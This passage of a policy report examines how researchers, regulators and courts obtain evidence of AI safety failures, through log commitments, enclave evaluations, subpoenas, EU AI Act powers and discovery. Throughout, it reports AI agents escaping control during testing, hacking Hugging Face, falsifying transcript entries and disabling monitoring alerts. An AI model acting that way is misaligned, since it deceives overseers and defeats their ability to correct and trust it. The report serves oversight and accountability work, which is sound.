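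The most important condition for a safe harbour is that the company can't be the only judge of a researcher's good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher qualified, which makes the protection least reliable when a finding embarrasses the company.

A year later, a wider group including Longpre proposed a full reporting system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would file flaw reports in a standard format and follow common rules. Developers would accept reports about all kinds of flaws and protect the people who sent them. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone affected, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others.

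Adoption has been uneven. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a ready-made safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from suing researchers, grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service, and support them if someone else sues. The announcement listed Anthropic as a customer but named no company that had adopted the new terms.

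OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control of their own programmes, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and decides which of them to use, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find but asks them to coordinate the timing. OpenAI's 2025 bounties for getting past its models' biological safeguards offered up to $25,000 but required participants to sign an NDA that barred them from disclosing their findings.

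Developers can protect outside testers without waiting for legislation. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can post explicit permission to test on its website, along with a promise not to retaliate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing similar protection into assessors' contracts.

### Fingerprints for a log

Suppose a developer runs a safety test 500 times on March 3, and the log records 12 runs in which the model tried to escape. The developer doesn't want to publish the log, but it can use a cryptographic commitment to prove later that nobody has altered it.

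The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, which serves as its fingerprint. One standard function, SHA-256, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the result begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. The commitment then works like this:

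1. The company adds a long random number to the log and calculates the fingerprint of the combined file.
2. On March 3 it publishes the fingerprint somewhere it can't later edit, such as a newspaper. The log and the random number stay inside.
3. In September an inspector visits, and the company shows them both.
4. The inspector recalculates the fingerprint on a machine they trust, which they wipe before leaving, and compares it with the published one. If anyone has changed so much as a comma, the two won't match.

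The random number stops outsiders from guessing the log's contents. Without it, anyone who knew the layout of a short log could calculate the fingerprint for each number of escapes from 0 to 500 and see which one matched.

A match proves that the log existed in exactly this form by March 3. It doesn't prove that the log was complete or true. An engineer could have deleted the 12 escapes before anyone calculated the fingerprint. The company could also have run the test five times, published five fingerprints, and shown the inspector only the best log. And a commitment would have preserved the entries that agents falsified during the July attack.

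Companies can make some of this cheating harder by having software automatically fingerprint the log every hour and include the previous fingerprint in each new one. That leaves at most an hour to edit an entry before it is fingerprinted, and a missing hour breaks the chain. The company can still delete the log, but it can't hide that something is missing.

Fingerprints can also let an inspector check one record without seeing the rest. The company fingerprints each transcript, combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until a single fingerprint is left, which it publishes. To check one transcript out of 1,200, the inspector needs that transcript, its random number and at most 11 other fingerprints. A company could then show a regulator the transcript of a failure while keeping unrelated ones private.

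Anthropic already uses commitments on a large scale for flaws its models find in other people's software. On November 2, 2026, its public ledger held 7,349 fingerprints, one per finding. Anthropic reveals the details of a flaw after the software's maintainers have had time to fix it, and anyone can then check those details against the fingerprint. Withdrawn entries stay on the list. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the fingerprint. Only someone who saved an old copy of the page can independently prove when an entry appeared. Anthropic could use the same system for its own monitoring alerts and incident logs.

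That would also help potential whistleblowers. If OpenAI had published hourly fingerprints of its alert log in June, an employee worried about the June 27 alert would have had less reason to copy it. They could have given a regulator the time of the alert and the name of the tool, and the regulator could later have checked whether the entry had changed.

### Tests inside a secure enclave

A commitment still requires the inspector to read the record. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, lets two parties run a calculation on information that neither shows the other. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, using a secret key built in by the manufacturer. Both sides check that signature before they send anything in. The program then runs, releases only the agreed result, and shuts down.

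Developers can prepare for a test they have seen. To address this, the evaluator can keep the questions secret while the developer keeps the model secret.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for this purpose, tried it in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a rehearsal that used no secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run.

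*Attestable Audits* (2025) addressed the risk that a company could pass a test with one model and sell another. Its prototype tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in an enclave, and the design publishes signed results in a public registry so that users can check whether they are using the model that passed.

The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects including biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI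 model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could see neither the questions nor the answers.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges two weaknesses. AVERI couldn't inspect everything that ran in the enclave, because some of Google's code was proprietary and replacing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. The evaluators also relied on Google's services to verify the chip's signed report. People usually trust enclaves because the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to cheat, and have little reason to. That is less reassuring when the cloud provider also owns the model being tested. A regulator checking a company it distrusts should insist that the cloud and the verification come from somebody else.

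*Double Blind Evals* reports no safety scores, so the public learned that the method can work but not how the model performed. All of these trials tested models, and none involved searching a developer's monitoring records. In principle, a program in an enclave could search those records and report only how many alerts of a certain type it found.

### Supervised computers and confidential interviews

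In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues considered the harder problem of how rival states could check each other's AI development without stealing each other's secrets. Drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, they concluded that enclaves in today's AI chips probably aren't secure enough for this. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of major companies' chips, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant technologies in 2024.

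They suggest supervised computers as an alternative. The inspectors supply and operate the machines, so they can trust the results, while the company controls the room and can make sure that only the agreed information gets out. It might search people for storage devices as they leave and shield the room against radio signals. The inspectors could run safety tests on a model there, or repeat random parts of its training to check that the company had described them accurately. Courts already use a simpler arrangement, in which one side's experts read the other's source code in a supervised room. Baker and colleagues say that clusters of such computers still need to be built. A company might also doctor its data so that a false account of the training passes the check.

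Interviews with staff need no new hardware, and they can fill the main gap in a commitment, because only someone who was there can say that a week is missing from a log. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially read some of their company's declarations and meet regularly with inspectors to point out anything false. Limiting the questions to a narrow, agreed list would protect unrelated secrets. METR's conversations with OpenAI researchers in the summer were a modest version of this, on terms the company had agreed to.

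A large workforce makes a cover-up difficult. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. But a company could share a damaging fact with only a few loyal people, and honest employees can miss such a fact, as OpenAI's incident leaders missed the message board.

Interviews will also become less useful as AI takes over more of the work, because fewer people will witness what happens. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI agents to report violations themselves. No agent reported the July attack to a human, which gives little reason to rely on such reporting yet.

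## What governments can compel companies to hand over

A government authority can order a company to produce its records and ask a court to punish a refusal, whereas embedded assessors see only what the company allows and black-box testers see none of its records. Alabama, California and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency, all made such demands of OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. California says it received little that wasn't already public.

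### How a demand works

An investigative subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony that an authority makes before any lawsuit. The FTC's version is called a civil investigative demand. *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, is a useful example because the whole document is public.

An authority first needs a statute that lets it investigate. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, relied on a state consumer-protection law. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), his office said it was investigating whether OpenAI's failure to keep its products safe had broken that law. Marshall didn't have to show a violation first. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* in 1950, American courts have generally enforced a demand if the inquiry is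 within the authority's powers, the demand is reasonably specific and the records are relevant.

Next, the authority serves the demand, which means delivering it in a legally valid way. Marshall's staff sent theirs by certified mail to OpenAI's general counsel on August 20, 2026, and gave the company until 10 a.m. on September 14 to respond.

The duty to preserve evidence can begin before a subpoena arrives. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent Sam Altman a letter from 15 state attorneys general, including Marshall. It listed eleven kinds of records to keep and warned that a court might penalise OpenAI for losing them. The letter was only a request, but a company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, and after receiving the letter OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't expect one. Marshall's subpoena also requires OpenAI to identify who destroyed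 any relevant document that no longer exists, when and why. An employee who fears that a log will disappear can therefore tell an attorney general about it instead of copying it.

The lawyers then negotiate, and companies usually propose searching fewer people's files or covering a shorter period, and delivering documents in batches. Authorities often agree, since they would otherwise have to read everything they asked for. The FTC's rules require recipients of its demands to raise any problems with its staff, normally within two weeks.

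If the talks fail, the company can ask the agency or a court to narrow or cancel the demand, or the agency can ask a judge to enforce it. Ignoring a subpoena usually brings no automatic fine, but disobeying the judge's order is contempt of court. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* noted that Alabama's document states no penalty. OpenAI could also argue that Alabama's courts have no power over a Californian company in this matter, which might take months to resolve even if OpenAI lost.

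A confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse a company from a government demand for records, because two private parties can't cancel a duty that one of them owes to the state. Most such agreements allow disclosures that the law requires. A trade-secret claim usually affects only how the authority must handle the record. California law, however, lets owners keep trade secrets out of evidence unless that would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. In Alabama, whoever compiles OpenAI's response must swear that the company withheld nothing except on the basis of a legal privilege, so the company can't withhold a document just because it is confidential.

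### What limits a demand

Legal privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and most material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. It doesn't protect the underlying facts. Forwarding the June 27 alert to a lawyer would not have made it privileged, but a lawyer's notes from interviewing the on-call staff about it probably would be. A company can therefore keep its most candid account of a failure from the state by having lawyers run the internal investigation. Alabama requires OpenAI to list the author, date and subject of each document it withholds as privileged, so the state can at least challenge the claim.

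An authority's remit also limits what it can compel. Alabama did not mention Alabama consumers or conduct directed at the state in any of its requests, which The Next Web considered the obvious basis for an objection. Consumer law is also an awkward fit for the incident, because the company that the agents broke into was not complaining about a product it had bought. An authority can most easily get around this by investigating what the developer told the public about its safety, since misleading customers is a standard consumer-protection violation.

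The authority also needs staff who can understand what it receives. Even METR's investigators had to give most of the transcripts to AI agents to read. Marshall's office asked for documents as single-page images, no more than 1,000 to a folder, on CD-ROM, DVD or an external hard drive. These instructions seem written for ordinary business files, and a transcript of two million tokens would fill roughly 3,000 pages. This need not be a serious obstacle, because the subpoena accepts databases in their original form and lets the two sides agree on another format, but someone in Marshall's office would have to know what to ask for.

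States can subpoena a company jointly. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about its business practices and effects on users. New York's office sent the subpoena, according to TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*.

### Alabama's sixteen requests

Alabama asked for much of the evidence that METR never saw. OpenAI must produce everything relating to the intrusion and the testing that led to it, including anything about when the company learned of the intrusion. That should cover the June 27 alert, the on-call staff's advice and what employees wrote to each other. The demand extends to every earlier version of a document, so it should also cover the drafts of METR's report that OpenAI commented on. Another request covers all materials about the research model. The natural reading includes materials about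 its training, which METR had to leave out.

Marshall's office also requested any complaints about the safety of model testing. The emails in which two employees warned executives about weak monitoring are examples of such complaints. OpenAI was free not to mention them when it answered Congressman Greg Casar, but it can't lawfully leave them out of its answer to a valid subpoena that covers them.

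Request 8 is more troubling because OpenAI would have to compile a list of its own internal critics to comply. Alabama wants the company to identify every employee, officer and agent who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. Investigators have a good reason to want those names, because these people know where the evidence is. The attorneys general had demanded in their August letter that OpenAI not punish anyone for protected whistleblowing, and The Next Web thought the letter and the subpoena worked together. But the letter has no legal force, and whistleblower law protects only some of the people who would be on the list. Alabama could have asked for the complaints first, with job titles in place of names, and then requested the names it needed.

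What OpenAI produced by the September deadline is still not public. In August it promised to share its technical report with the authorities, and it published that report two days after Marshall announced the subpoena.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30 and announced it the next day (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16.

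In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling.

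If the state's description is accurate, OpenAI gave METR's investigators, who had no legal powers, far more than it gave the attorney general of its home state. This makes sense from the company's point of view, because OpenAI could redact METR's report and METR couldn't fine anyone, while anything OpenAI gives the attorney general may become evidence against it. Legal power can entitle an authority to documents, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to hand over as little as they can defend.

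According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and a swarm of agents that broke into another company might each count as one incident. Detailed information about all the incidents OpenAI knew of would have shown what it counted, but the state says the company refused to provide it.

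These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what the company left out of its answers.

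The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. The case has barely begun, but it entitles the state to discovery, which may produce the records that the state's subpoenas did not.

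Both states used OpenAI's own publications against it. Alabama copied phrases from an OpenAI blog post into its requests. California relied on OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A cautious company lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should publish less, but that also carries legal risk, because a company that says its testing is safe and keeps quiet about failures is easier to accuse of deception.

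### The FTC's demands

An FTC official confirmed in late September that the agency was investigating leading AI companies and METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The investigation began before the Hugging Face attack.

On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, each more than 50 pages long. Citing one anonymous source, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, and the marketing materials let it compare what a company advertised with what its incident records show. The source also said the agency planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to third-party AI organisations later.

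METR is an obvious candidate for one of those later demands, but whether it has received one is not public. It is also unclear whether the FTC suspects METR of anything or just wants its records. Federal law mostly keeps the FTC from suing genuine nonprofits for deceptive practices, but the agency can demand documents from anyone who has relevant information, so METR might have to hand over its files even if the FTC could never sue it. These demands have not led to a public settlement or lawsuit with either company, and the FTC keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders may hear nothing for a long time.

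### Demands on assessors

METR has records that a regulator would want, which may include the passages that OpenAI redacted from the summer report and the private reports METR wrote for the companies it has examined. Its confidentiality agreements with those companies would not be a defence against a valid demand.

A developer that expects a government to demand assessors' records will give assessors less. It could let them read transcripts on its own machines but take nothing away, which is roughly what OpenAI did with the raw transcripts in the summer. It could also forbid them to keep notes or ask them to report findings orally. Assessors might write more cautiously, knowing that a government lawyer may read their drafts. Regulators would also lose out, because they can only get an assessor's frank opinion while assessors have access.

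The damage should be smaller than it first appears, because the FTC can already demand the original records from OpenAI. An assessor's file mainly adds an expert's opinion of those records and a way to check whether the company produced them all. If METR's notes mention a transcript that OpenAI did not produce, the FTC can ask why. The file is therefore most useful when a company is hiding records.

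The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *United States v. Arthur Young* in 1984. The tax authorities wanted an accounting firm's internal papers about a client, and the firm argued that companies would stop being candid with auditors if the government could read them. The court refused to create a privilege, reasoning that independent auditors owe a duty to the public. But public companies can't respond to such a ruling by going without an auditor, because they are required to have one, whereas AI developers can mostly go without an outside assessor. Until a law requires outside assessment, regulators would be wise to ask the company first and go to the assessor only for what the company refuses to provide. Congress could also protect an assessor's opinions and drafts while still letting the government demand the factual records.

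### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers specifically for general-purpose models. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office, and they have been enforceable since August 2, 2026.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. If the documents are insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through the model's ordinary programming interface or by deeper technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. Unlike METR at OpenAI, these experts would have access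 that the company can't lawfully refuse. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the market.

Under Article 78, which covers confidentiality, authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, must protect trade secrets and source code, and must delete data they no longer need. A developer can cite these duties to dispute the scope of a request, but not to refuse a valid one.

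Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion that gave the Commission an incomplete list of its safety incidents could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For developers with a turnover of €500 million or less, the maximum is €15 million. The Commission would set the fine according to how serious the offence was and how long it lasted, and the company could appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

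The Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as well as outright refusals, if the company acted intentionally or negligently. If OpenAI had sent the Commission the kind of response that California describes, the Commission could have fined it for that response without first proving that its testing was unsafe.

The Act would still be poorly suited to investigating the July attack. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it probably doesn't cover the research model behind most of the attack. The Commission would have stronger grounds to demand records about GPT-5.6 Sol, but few of the attackers ran on it.

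Three weeks after enforcement began, The Next Web wrote that Europe had no action equivalent to Alabama's subpoena. No fine under Article 101 has become public since. The Commission may have sent requests that outsiders don't know about, because the Act doesn't require it to announce them. It can also hold an informal dialogue with a developer before sending one.

### Duties to report without being asked

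A subpoena works only if the authority knows there is something to ask about. Reporting duties are supposed to solve that problem. Under SB 53, frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is injured or killed
- a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, leads to actual harm
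- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so only the fourth kind could apply. Agents falsified entries in their transcripts, and OpenAI had designed ExploitGym to test hacking, not deception. But the episode would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the company is the first to judge whether it did. Many of the 80 losses of control in California's complaint may not have required a report.

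New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses a similar definition with a shorter deadline. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. The Next Web wrote that the relevant European duties don't begin until August 2027, but that date seems to apply to the rules for high-risk AI systems.

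| Law | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
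| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

OpenAI announced its responsibility a day after discovering it, which would have met any of these deadlines, so speed was not the main problem in July. But an SB 53 report could have left out the earlier warnings, as the announcement did. California's reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The deadline also runs from the day the company discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't follow up its alerts has less to report.

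A separate provision of SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries give the state some information about models that are never sold, including ones like the research model in the July attack. But they rely on the company's own assessment and can omit evidence that would lead a reader to a different conclusion.

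The federal government has started to demand reports too. Curi reported that in October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced a mandate for all companies in the industry to notify the government immediately of incidents and to fix them. The announcement came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites. It is unclear which law would let the government punish a company that ignored the mandate.

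In September 2026, Republican senators blocked an attempt to fast-track a bill to create a permanent AI safety board. A single objection can stop a fast-track request, so the result is weak evidence of how a full vote would go. The case for a board modelled on the NTSB is that it would have both legal powers and experts to investigate failures. METR had the expertise but not the powers, and the attorneys general, who have the powers, have few experts and want to win cases. The case against a board is that Congress would be creating an agency before anyone has settled methods for investigating AI failures, and that the board would duplicate existing authorities and hold another copy of company secrets that could be stolen. METR learned a lot from a short inquiry, which weakens the first objection. The risk of theft is a more serious concern, but a board could reduce it by reading the most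 sensitive records on the company's premises.

### What happens to filed secrets

Records given to a government can stay confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use assessments and covered employees' reports from California's public-records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report containing only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. The state may pass reports to the governor, legislators or the federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets and security.

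Federal law also protects what companies hand over. The public can't use the Freedom of Information Act to get material that a company gave the FTC in response to a civil investigative demand. For other federal agencies, the act exempts confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that a company doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm to qualify. It may be enough that the company normally keeps the information private and the government promised to do the same. The exemption could therefore cover an embarrassing alert as well as a training method.

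Companies would fight these demands harder if the documents they filed became public. In December 2025 xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta over a different state law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quoted xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The constitutional argument has some basis, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a government that promises to keep a trade secret and then discloses it may owe the owner compensation. A government that keeps filings confidential avoids most of that dispute.

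When a report to a regulator is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator understood it or acted on it. Nor can it be read by a safety researcher at another company who might recognise the failure and know how to prevent it. Regulators could publish more without giving away secrets, for example by releasing the date and type of each incident and the developer's name, though SB 53's annual report will leave out the name.

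Information that a company files with an authority usually becomes public when the authority takes the company to court, and the authority chooses what to include. OpenAI told Bonta's office privately about the 80 losses of control, and the public learned of them because he put the number in his complaint. If he had settled with the company in October, the number might still be confidential.

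## Evidence obtained through lawsuits

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack entitles the state to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Private plaintiffs have the same right. A bereaved family can demand internal messages that OpenAI never showed METR, but only if its claim reaches discovery without being settled first.

### From complaint to public exhibit

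A lawsuit starts with a complaint, which is normally public but contains only what the plaintiff already knows. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, after his suicide at age 16. They could quote his conversations with ChatGPT at length because they had found them on his phone, but had no such source for what had happened inside OpenAI.

The company usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then decides whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Judges often hold back discovery until they have ruled on such a request. Plaintiffs may therefore need specific facts about the company's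 conduct before they can get its records of that conduct. xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI ended at this stage in 2026, when a judge found that a second version of the complaint still alleged too little (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*).

If the case survives, the plaintiff's lawyers send written requests for documents and question witnesses under oath in sessions called depositions. Under the federal rules, a request must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The company can object that a request doesn't meet this standard, or that the documents are legally privileged. Reviewing the documents is slow. An order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc* (2025) records that, in the copyright cases against it, OpenAI had agreed by July 2025 to review up to 667,000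 documents, and that the news publishers were complaining about how few it had produced.

Plaintiffs have to answer requests for evidence too. OpenAI sought the prompts that the New York Times had used to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles, and wanted to question the newspaper's consultant (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, 2026). The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial, along with any videos and eulogies. A newspaper can cope with the requests OpenAI made of the Times, but some families would rather not sue than answer one like the Raines received.

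Before handing over sensitive records, the company normally gets a protective order, which limits who may see the records and how they may be used. The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) in the authors' suits against OpenAI lets the company label records "confidential," "attorneys' eyes only," or "source code," and lets the other side challenge those labels. Under the stricter labels, the plaintiff's lawyers and experts can read a document, but the plaintiff usually can't.

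The public has no general right to read what the lawyers exchange. It first gets a chance to see a document when a lawyer attaches it to a court filing. The company can then ask the judge to seal the document, but it needs a stronger reason than it needed for the protective order. Federal courts in California require "compelling reasons" to seal filings closely connected to the merits of a case.

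| Stage | Who gains access to the company's records |
|---|---|
| Complaint | Nobody; the public learns what the plaintiff already had |
| Request to dismiss | Nobody |
| Discovery | The plaintiff's lawyers and experts |
| Filing of exhibits | The judge, and the public unless the court seals them |
| Unsealing | The public, except for redacted passages |
| Trial | The jury, and usually anyone in the courtroom |
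| Settlement, at any stage | Nobody new; the lawyers usually have to return or destroy what they received |

Very few civil cases reach trial. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A judge let most of her case go ahead, and the court scheduled a trial for November 2026. In January 2026 she and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google on undisclosed terms. The settlement cancelled the trial, where the public might have seen the companies' records.

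Evidence in a published court ruling stays public even if the case later settles. Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion to settle their copyright case before trial, but the judge had already written in a public ruling that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books.

### Reading secrets in a locked room

Companies won't let some evidence leave their premises because it is too valuable or too large. In the copyright suits, this was the text that OpenAI had used to train its models. *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (Rao and Crudo, 2025) describes how lawyers adapted their existing rules for inspecting an opponent's source code to cover training data.

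In the first such arrangement, for a group of authors, OpenAI put the data on a computer in its San Francisco office with no internet or network access (Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data*, 2024). The newspapers' version, approved by a judge in October 2024, is in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2024). It works like this:

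- Reviewers sign an NDA, and the newspapers give OpenAI their names five business days before they first see the data. They show photo identification and sign a log on every visit.
- They work on a secured laptop that connects to a host computer holding the data, but not to any unauthorised device.
- They can't bring in phones, cameras, computers or drives, except to copy their notes at the end of the day while OpenAI supervises.
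- Their notes may record statistics, such as the number of matches for an article, but may not copy the training data. They can't encrypt the notes.
- OpenAI may watch them from outside the room, but only to make sure that nobody copies or transmits anything.
- To take an extract away for a court filing, they save it in a special folder. OpenAI has seven business days to produce it or object.

If OpenAI objects to an extract and the two sides can't agree, a judge decides. METR's investigators could not appeal to a judge when OpenAI cut their report. Microsoft agreed to nearly the same protocol (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order Re*, 2025), and Anthropic accepted a similar one in the authors' suit against it (*Bartz v Anthropic stipulation re training data*, 2025).

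A judge can also order a company to produce more than it wants to. In the first authors' case, OpenAI offered 20,000 words from one dataset and argued that producing the whole dataset would put the data on a less secure system. The court ordered OpenAI to produce all of it anyway, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), but kept the dataset's size and technical details sealed and required an updated security plan.

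During the newspapers' inspection, on November 14, 2024, OpenAI engineers erased all the programs and search results that the newspapers' experts had stored on one of two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that OpenAI had set up for them. The newspapers' lawyers wrote that they had "no reason to believe" this was intentional (quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*), but the newspapers still had to redo the work at considerable cost. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested (eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*). Whoever was at fault, the plaintiffs had stored their work on a machine that their opponent controlled. A neutral third party could have kept a backup without giving either side access to anything new.

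Searching was also slow. Rao and Crudo report that the authors had to cancel a search for one of their books because it was going to take more than six hours.

The most serious complaint came in July 2026, when the Times and 16 other media organisations asked the judge to penalise OpenAI. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their articles (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reported that the publishers relied on a recent deposition in which an OpenAI employee allegedly contradicted the company's earlier claims. OpenAI did not immediately comment, and the accusation is one side's account. If it is true, the rules about phones and notes mattered much less than the experts not knowing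 which tools to ask for. The publishers could at least question an employee under oath, which METR could not do.

### The 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to know what ChatGPT had told its users. On May 13, 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", including conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended that September.

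The publishers then agreed to a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, but reserved the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused on November 7 and ordered the company to produce the whole sample, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). She reasoned that a complete analysis needed even the seemingly irrelevant conversations. For example, it helps OpenAI if ChatGPT rarely reproduces articles, but nobody can calculate how often it does so from only the conversations that involve the publishers' work.

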